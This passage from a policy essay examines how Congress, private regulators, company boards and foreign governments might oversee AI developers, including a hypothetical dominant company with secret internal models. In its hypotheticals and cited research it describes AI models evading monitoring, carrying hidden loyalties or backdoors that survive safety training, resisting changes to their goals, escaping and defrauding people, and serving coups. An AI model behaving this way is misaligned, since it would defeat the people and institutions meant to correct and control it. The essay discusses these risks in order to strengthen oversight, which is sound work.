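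| Refuse money for a programme | A majority in either chamber | Veto a spending bill he dislikes, at the risk of a government shutdown |
| Pass an AI law | A House majority and, for most bills, 60 senators | Veto it |

Subpoenas are the quickest of these powers. The chair of the House Oversight Committee normally has to consult the senior minority member before issuing one but does not need that member's consent, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), though the House still has to adopt its rules in January. A chair could use a subpoena to order OpenAI to answer Senator Hawley's 16 questions.

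Enforcing such an order is slower. Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness who defies a subpoena, but Trump's appointees would decide whether to bring the case. A chamber can instead ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The White House has already signalled resistance. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that on 9 November White House counsel William Scharf warned the incoming Oversight chair, Robert Garcia, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality".

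Control of the Senate also affects who can run the agencies. If all 44 Republicans supported a nominee to lead the Commerce Department, Trump would still need at least six Democrats, with the vice president breaking the tie. Those Democrats could demand commitments on chip licences or AI testing before agreeing.

Congress can set more specific limits through spending bills. It could forbid Commerce to use any funds to approve certain chip sales, and Trump would have to accept the ban or veto the whole bill. But spending limits work only if agencies obey them. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House science committee, told FedScoop that she wants more prescriptive language because agencies have withheld money that Congress told them to spend (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

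New duties for AI companies, however, would require a law, which Trump could veto. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach the two-thirds required to override a veto. Some AI bills have supporters in both parties, and Trump might sign one.

A law could also give the companies' overseers powers they might misuse. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A planned bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The president can dismiss both secretaries, so they could fail to act against a company he favoured or use their powers to punish one he disliked.

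### Inquiries, rival committees and new friends

Many of the planned inquiries concern officials' conduct. Garcia and Jamie Raskin, who is expected to lead the House Judiciary Committee, want to examine the Trump family's business dealings. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, has promised an investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The statements collected by Hendrix and Jackson also include a letter in which 37 House Democrats ask federal agencies to investigate Google over AI in schools. Democrats also plan to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, but that inquiry will have to compete with the others for attention.

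It is unclear which committee would lead on AI. In October Jeffries did not rule out creating a select panel on AI. By November some Democrats in line to lead committees were working against the panel to keep their own authority over the subject. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over him. Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

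The rivalry between committees gives some protection against capture. A company that won over the chair of a single AI panel could stall everything, but with several committees it would have to persuade more people. If each committee holds only one hearing on a break-in, though, none may learn enough to question the engineers properly. A select panel that investigated incidents while other committees kept their subpoena powers would avoid much of this problem. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to advise Congress on incidents, but a caucus has no power to compel evidence.

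The industry is adjusting to the new majority. Nvidia has looked for lobbyists with Democratic connections. Before the election, Conway started Project Blueprint to repair relations between the AI industry and the Democratic Party and hired Jay Carney, President Barack Obama's former press secretary. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

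The five members of the House Democrats' AI commission, who are preparing the party's AI policy, have also received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors, according to *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, an investigation by The Lever published in Truthout. Conway and his wife gave $58,000 to Lofgren's campaign and fundraising committees. Some of the support came from the side that wants stricter rules. A Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a co-chair, who won a close primary.

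The commission's members have proposed restraints despite these ties. Lieu wants the shutdown power, Gottheimer has proposed federal security standards for AI agents, and Foushee has promised transparency rules. Any favour to a donor is more likely to appear later, as an exemption added during drafting or a bill that a chair never brings to a vote.

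## If an AI company outgrew its overseers, and what could replace government

During the 2026 disputes, the government and the public could both turn to another AI developer. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic lost one, and when Fable 5 went offline, its users had other models. Sceptics worry more about a future company so far ahead that nobody could replace it.

### A company with no close rival

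Suppose one American developer has built models far better than anyone else's, and no official has taken its money. The company sells a weaker version to the public and keeps the best one for its own staff. The armed forces use its products to plan operations and find software flaws, and banks, hospitals and power companies rely on them too.

Keeping a model inside the company is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, expects companies to do more of it for commercial reasons. Researchers are the scarcest workers at an AI company, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than as a product. The model helps build a better one, which does more of the research, and the leading company pulls further ahead. Selling the model would help rivals catch up.

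A lead of a few months could become a very large advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that better hardware, better algorithms and later refinements together had the same effect as multiplying training computation by more than 30 each year. At that rate, a company six months ahead would have the equivalent of about five and a half times its rival's computation.

It also matters who inside the company can use the best model. If only a few leaders have access, hardly anyone else will know what the model can do or what those leaders ask it to do. Someone who can change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, could tell the model to serve their own interests. Stix and colleagues cite a small example in which xAI's Grok 3 for a time had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading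 misinformation". Outsiders could discover this because Grok 3 was a public product, but they would not have that opportunity with an internal model.

### How honest officials might give way

Suppose the company tells the government that its best internal model evaded monitoring for several days, and says it has fixed the problem. Some officials want to suspend the model for two months while outsiders examine it. Their colleagues could refuse for reasons unrelated to bribery.

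The armed forces might not be able to manage without the company. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to switch, and rival products were available. If no rival product were nearly as good, a general who stopped using the company's would be sure to lose capability in order to avoid a danger that might never arise, so the company wouldn't have to threaten anyone to keep the military as a customer.

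Officials might also be unable to judge whether the problem was fixed. In the dispute over Fable 5, outside experts could check Anthropic's claims by comparing its model with others on the market, but nobody outside the company could do this for a secret model that had no equal. The government could hire its own testers, but they would depend on the company to give them access and explain what they saw.

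Fear of China would be another reason to refuse. In the hypothetical case, this argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company twelve months ahead of its Chinese competitors could lose two months and still be ten months ahead. But officials might doubt their estimate of China's progress, and the company would have a strong incentive to encourage those doubts.

Finally, the government might share the company's gains. The administration discussed taking a stake in OpenAI and arranged to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from China. A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $5 trillion would be worth $250 billion. If the Treasury owned that stake, it would lose $50 billion if a suspension cut the share price by a fifth. Millions of voters would also lose money through their pension funds.

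A company has to bribe officials one at a time, but one argument about China or the stock market can persuade a whole cabinet.

One proposal for reducing the secrecy could increase this risk. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might give the government information about their internal models in exchange for energy resources and better security. Officials would learn more, but they would also have invested in the company's success. A legal duty to report would give them the same information without such an exchange.

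### Using AI to seize power

Accommodation leaves the government in place. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a worse outcome, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take power illegally. They point out that anyone seizing a country has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who can refuse to shoot and civil servants who can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems did those jobs, the group would need far fewer willing people.

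South Korea shows how much such refusals can matter. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had pardoned Samsung's Lee Jae-yong, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers acted half-heartedly, protesters got in their way, and the legislators met and voted against the decree within hours. If the troops had been obedient machines, they might have kept the legislators out.

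Davidson and his co-authors identify three main dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president or chief executive could have AI systems built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve him while it appears to work normally for its customers. If that model later helps to build new ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
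- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of models that are exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Secret loyalty would be the hardest of these to guard against. Anthropic says it cannot alter a model once it is running on the Pentagon's own systems, but a developer could already have built in a hidden loyalty during training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviour that survived standard safety training. Anthropic's researchers then found that they could detect when the behaviour was about to occur from fairly simple measurements of those models' internal activity. Nobody knows whether such methods would work on a model whose developer had tried to defeat them.

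Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and today's armed forces still depend on people who can disobey. Such a coup becomes plausible only if governments give AI systems control of weapons and essential administration. A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring human approval for certain actions, or by making the armed forces buy from several developers so that no single hidden loyalty could spread throughout the forces. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful models.

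This argument also complicates the case for government control, because a head of state might carry out the coup. A president who took over the leading company would have the same dangerous capability as its founder and would also command the army.

### What the state would still control

Defenders of government can reply that officials could restrain even this company without understanding its model, because its buildings, bank accounts and staff would be within reach of the police. A judge could jail an executive for contempt. The government could cancel the company's contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make chip suppliers fill other orders first. The company's data centres would use as much electricity as a city, so it could not hide them, or run them for long if someone disconnected the power.

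Taking control of the company would be harder than stopping it. People who study AI risk disagree about whether a government could do it and know that it had succeeded. Suppose officials take over when AI systems already do most of the company's research, and they order those systems to train a new model that will obey the government. The officials would need people who could tell whether the systems had followed the order or had secretly preserved the values their makers had given them. The company's own researchers would have the same difficulty, but they would know the systems much better.

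The company could also prepare for a takeover by training its models to resist changes to their goals. It might believe it was protecting the public from a bad government.

One answer is that officials would pressure the company's employees to manage the AI for them, since most employees would cooperate rather than go to prison. The government could also test the new model in thousands of simulated situations or use a competitor's AI to look for deception. These methods are less reassuring if the staff no longer fully understand their own systems, or if the competitor's AI is much weaker. But if officials still could not trust the new model, they could close the data centres and wait for a more cooperative company to catch up.

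The government's power to stop the company therefore looks more secure than its power to direct it. But stopping it would mean giving up services that the armed forces and much of the economy relied on, so a threat to stop it would be most believable early on, before that dependence had grown.

Officials might not recognise in time that an AI company was outgrowing its overseers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while courts and legislatures kept roughly their present speed. If technology moved ten times faster, the 27 days Anthropic waited for its first court ruling would bring about nine months of technical change at today's pace, and the 28 months between Edward Doheny's payment and the orders to stop drilling would bring about 23 years' worth.

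Such a speed-up is far from certain. According to the paper, gains would probably be slower wherever research depends on expensive or lengthy experiments. Officials could also use AI to work faster, although a hearing that requires public notice would still take weeks.

The hypothetical case combines several predictions with things that have already begun to happen.

| Premise | Status in late 2026 |
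|---|---|
| One company gains a large and lasting lead | Forecast; several developers still compete closely |
| It keeps its best models for internal use | Partly observed; an internal OpenAI model was involved in most of the attack on Hugging Face |
| The armed forces cannot easily replace it | Partly observed; American forces kept using Claude after talks with Anthropic collapsed |
| AI systems do most of its research | Forecast |
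| Officials react too late | Forecast; in June 2026 they acted within three days of a launch, but that model was public |

The forecasts partly depend on one another. If AI took over most research, a lasting lead and a late reaction would both become more likely. If research still depended mainly on people, rivals could hire them and the company would be much easier to oversee.

### Private regulators with government licences

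If government might fail in these ways, it makes sense to look for a check that does not depend on it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose moving most of the daily work of regulation to private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate.

Under their plan, legislators decide what result they want, and private regulators compete to find ways to achieve it. Suppose the aim is to prevent AI models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. The government sets a date by which every leading developer must hire a licensed testing firm. A group of public experts grants licences to firms whose tests give high confidence that a model does not provide such help. Each developer chooses a firm, pays it and submits to its requirements. The experts keep checking the results and can suspend or revoke the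 licence of a firm that becomes careless.

Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government agency and would profit from inventing better tests. Officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a cheating competitor.

But the company being inspected would choose and pay its private regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulator might help its client cheat, and that the market would not work well if only two or three companies developed a type of AI. They cite as a warning the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes. In the hypothetical case, one developer would pay most of the fees that private regulators collect. A regulator that lost this client might have to close, so the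 developer could get lenient treatment by mentioning that it was considering a switch to another regulator.

An AI law could collect a fee from every developer and use the money to pay randomly assigned testing firms. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit. In the experiment, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and other people spot-checked the auditors' work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

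Someone would still have to run the lottery and revoke licences, and Hadfield and Clark say their model cannot supply the political will to regulate. But the model could spread the responsibility across countries, because each government would license private regulators for its own market. If American officials tolerated a careless regulator, Canada or Japan could refuse to recognise its work, and a developer that wanted to sell there would have to hire a better one.

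### A liability shield for certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball, who later criticised the export directive on Fable 5, proposes voluntary private oversight. Developers who joined would be protected from certain lawsuits.

A government commission would license private bodies that set safety standards and audit their members once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort, the law of compensation for harm, when a customer misused its model. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball thinks the protection is reasonable because people can misuse AI for almost anything, and nobody sues a telephone company over a fraudster's calls. He also doubts that randomly chosen juries should write the first standards for the technology.

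To discourage companies from choosing the most lenient certifier, he would let the commission revoke the licence of any certifier that overlooked serious failures at one developer. All of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection, so each developer would want its certifier to be strict with the others.

This incentive could fail with a dominant company. Revoking the licence would immediately expose the military's main supplier to lawsuits, so the commission might consider the penalty too severe to use. The White House might also influence the federal officials and presidential appointees on the commission. Ball would also allow states to adopt the plan, in which case governors and state legislatures would appoint many of the members.

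A company that keeps its best model to itself also gains nothing by having it certified under the proposal, because the model has no outside customers who could misuse it. Ball would still let people sue developers for harm from their own use of a model, such as an internal system that escapes and defrauds people. In the hypothetical case, this ordinary liability might matter more than the certificate, but only after the harm was done.

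### Boards, trusts and evaluators inside the company

A company's directors can act without any official's permission and are entitled to see its secrets. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then belonged to a charity with no shareholders to satisfy, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without staff and money. Nvidia's directors gave in to pressure from the White House in 2026.

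Anthropic tried to make its directors more independent by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI would find it harder to change its current structure quietly, because it has made commitments to two state attorneys general.

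Stix and colleagues propose a board to oversee internal deployment and a technical team to enforce its decisions. Before staff could use a model, the company would test it for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Each employee's access would depend on what they needed for their work. This would make it harder for a chief executive to use a model secretly, but the same person might appoint the board and set its budget.

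Outside evaluators could work inside a developer for months, with access similar to an employee's. They would be much more likely to notice an internal problem than a visitor who receives a finished report. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI.

The evaluators' independence would depend on the terms of their access. If a company can end the arrangement at any time, an evaluator who wants to stay has a reason to soften criticism. A stronger agreement would run for a fixed period, let the evaluators choose what to examine, and allow them to take serious concerns to a public authority without the company's approval. If the company broke the agreement, the evaluators would need either a court to enforce it or the ability to publish what they knew.

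### Other governments

Foreign officials do not owe their jobs to the American president. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require safety measures and order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

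The EU's power over a company depends mostly on the company wanting to sell there. The AI Act excludes models used only for military purposes, and under one of its explanatory passages, the duties on developers should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. This is arguable, since an internal model that trains a commercial one might be essential to the product. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public release, though developers would probably contest that reading.

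The US government might also defend the company. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology firms. In June 2026, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight. A European government that relied on an American model would therefore have to consider what might happen if it angered the developer or the White House.

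Taiwan and the Netherlands have influence because the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. This would make it harder for a single government to shelter a dangerous company, but several governments would have to agree before they could control such a company.

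Australia's parliamentary inquiry has much less power. It can question witnesses in Australia and publish what it learns, but it can only recommend laws or penalties. Its evidence could still be useful to American voters if their own officials did not want to investigate.

| Check | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Does it need US courts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulator | The AI company | The company, by switching; the government, by revoking the licence | Yes, if the company refuses to comply in the United States |
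| Private certifier in Ball's plan | Probably the AI company | The company, by leaving; the commission, by revoking the licence | Yes, because the reward is protection in court |
| Company board or trust | The AI company | Usually shareholders or whoever appoints the members | Yes, for a serious dispute |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, donors or a public fund | The company, unless a contract or law prevents it | Yes, to enforce a right of access |
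| European Commission | EU taxpayers | The European Parliament | No |
| Australian inquiry | Australian taxpayers | The Australian parliament | No |

The private checks all need a judge at some point, but they could reduce how much people have to trust any one official, especially if a law barred the company from choosing or firing its inspector.

### Rules that depend less on honest officials

Legislators can write laws on the assumption that some officials will be corrupt, frightened or too impressed by a company. The first step is to put the company's duties in a statute. If Congress had written Biden's reporting rule into law, Trump could not have removed its basis by revoking an order. Even then, an agency might ignore violations, and the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law in a particular case.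 Congress can make such refusals harder by stating exactly what the agency must do and by when, and by giving others the right to act if it does nothing.

Suppose a law requires each large developer to report its most capable internal models every three months. If the reports go only to the Commerce Department, one official willing to help the company can ignore a missing report. If the developer must also send each report to congressional committees and state attorneys general, all of them will notice if it doesn't arrive. The law could let any of the attorneys general sue.

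Each added enforcer could also abuse its power. The blacklisting of Anthropic showed what an official can do to a company he dislikes. A law can limit such abuse by defining the violation narrowly, capping the penalty and leaving the final decision to a judge. Enforcers who share a fear of China may also all fail together, so the duty to report should not depend on whether anyone finds the timing convenient.

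Public disclosure would help people outside government to act. Biden's rule would have kept companies' reports confidential. A better rule would make developers disclose that they had a very capable internal model, along with the kinds of tests it had undergone, any serious incidents and roughly how many people could use it. They could withhold details that would help someone steal the model or copy an attack. Officials could disclose their meetings with the company and any financial interest they had in it, making it easier to connect a favour with a decision.

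Private lawsuits can enforce a law when officials lose interest. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a contractor has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and receive up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. If a developer lied to the Pentagon about a model's safety tests, one of its engineers could sue even if the Justice Department declined to join. The department can still ask a judge to dismiss the case, so the law offers only partial protection against an administration friendly to the developer.

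It is harder to let the general public sue over an unsafe model that has not yet hurt anyone, because Congress cannot waive the federal courts' requirement of a concrete injury. State courts follow their own rules on who can sue, so a state legislature could let residents enforce a disclosure duty in state court. Giving everyone this right would invite nuisance suits, and companies might respond by writing reports so vague that nobody could prove them false. A state could discourage both by limiting suits brought before anyone is hurt to clear failures, such as a missing report or a skipped audit, and by letting those plaintiffs win only a court order to comply.

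Much of this depends on someone inside the company speaking up. California already protects some safety employees who report a catastrophic danger. A stronger law would also cover contractors and embedded evaluators, and override any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from going to an enforcer. It could also let them choose among several enforcers, so that an employee who suspects the Commerce Department of protecting the company can report to another one.

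Even generous protection will achieve little if hardly anyone knows what the company is doing. The hypothetical developer could restrict its best model to a handful of executives and use AI systems for work that would once have needed hundreds of people. Legislators could require it to keep tamper-resistant records of who used the model and for what, and to let a minimum number of independent people see them. They would have to act while the company still employed enough people for someone to notice if it disobeyed.
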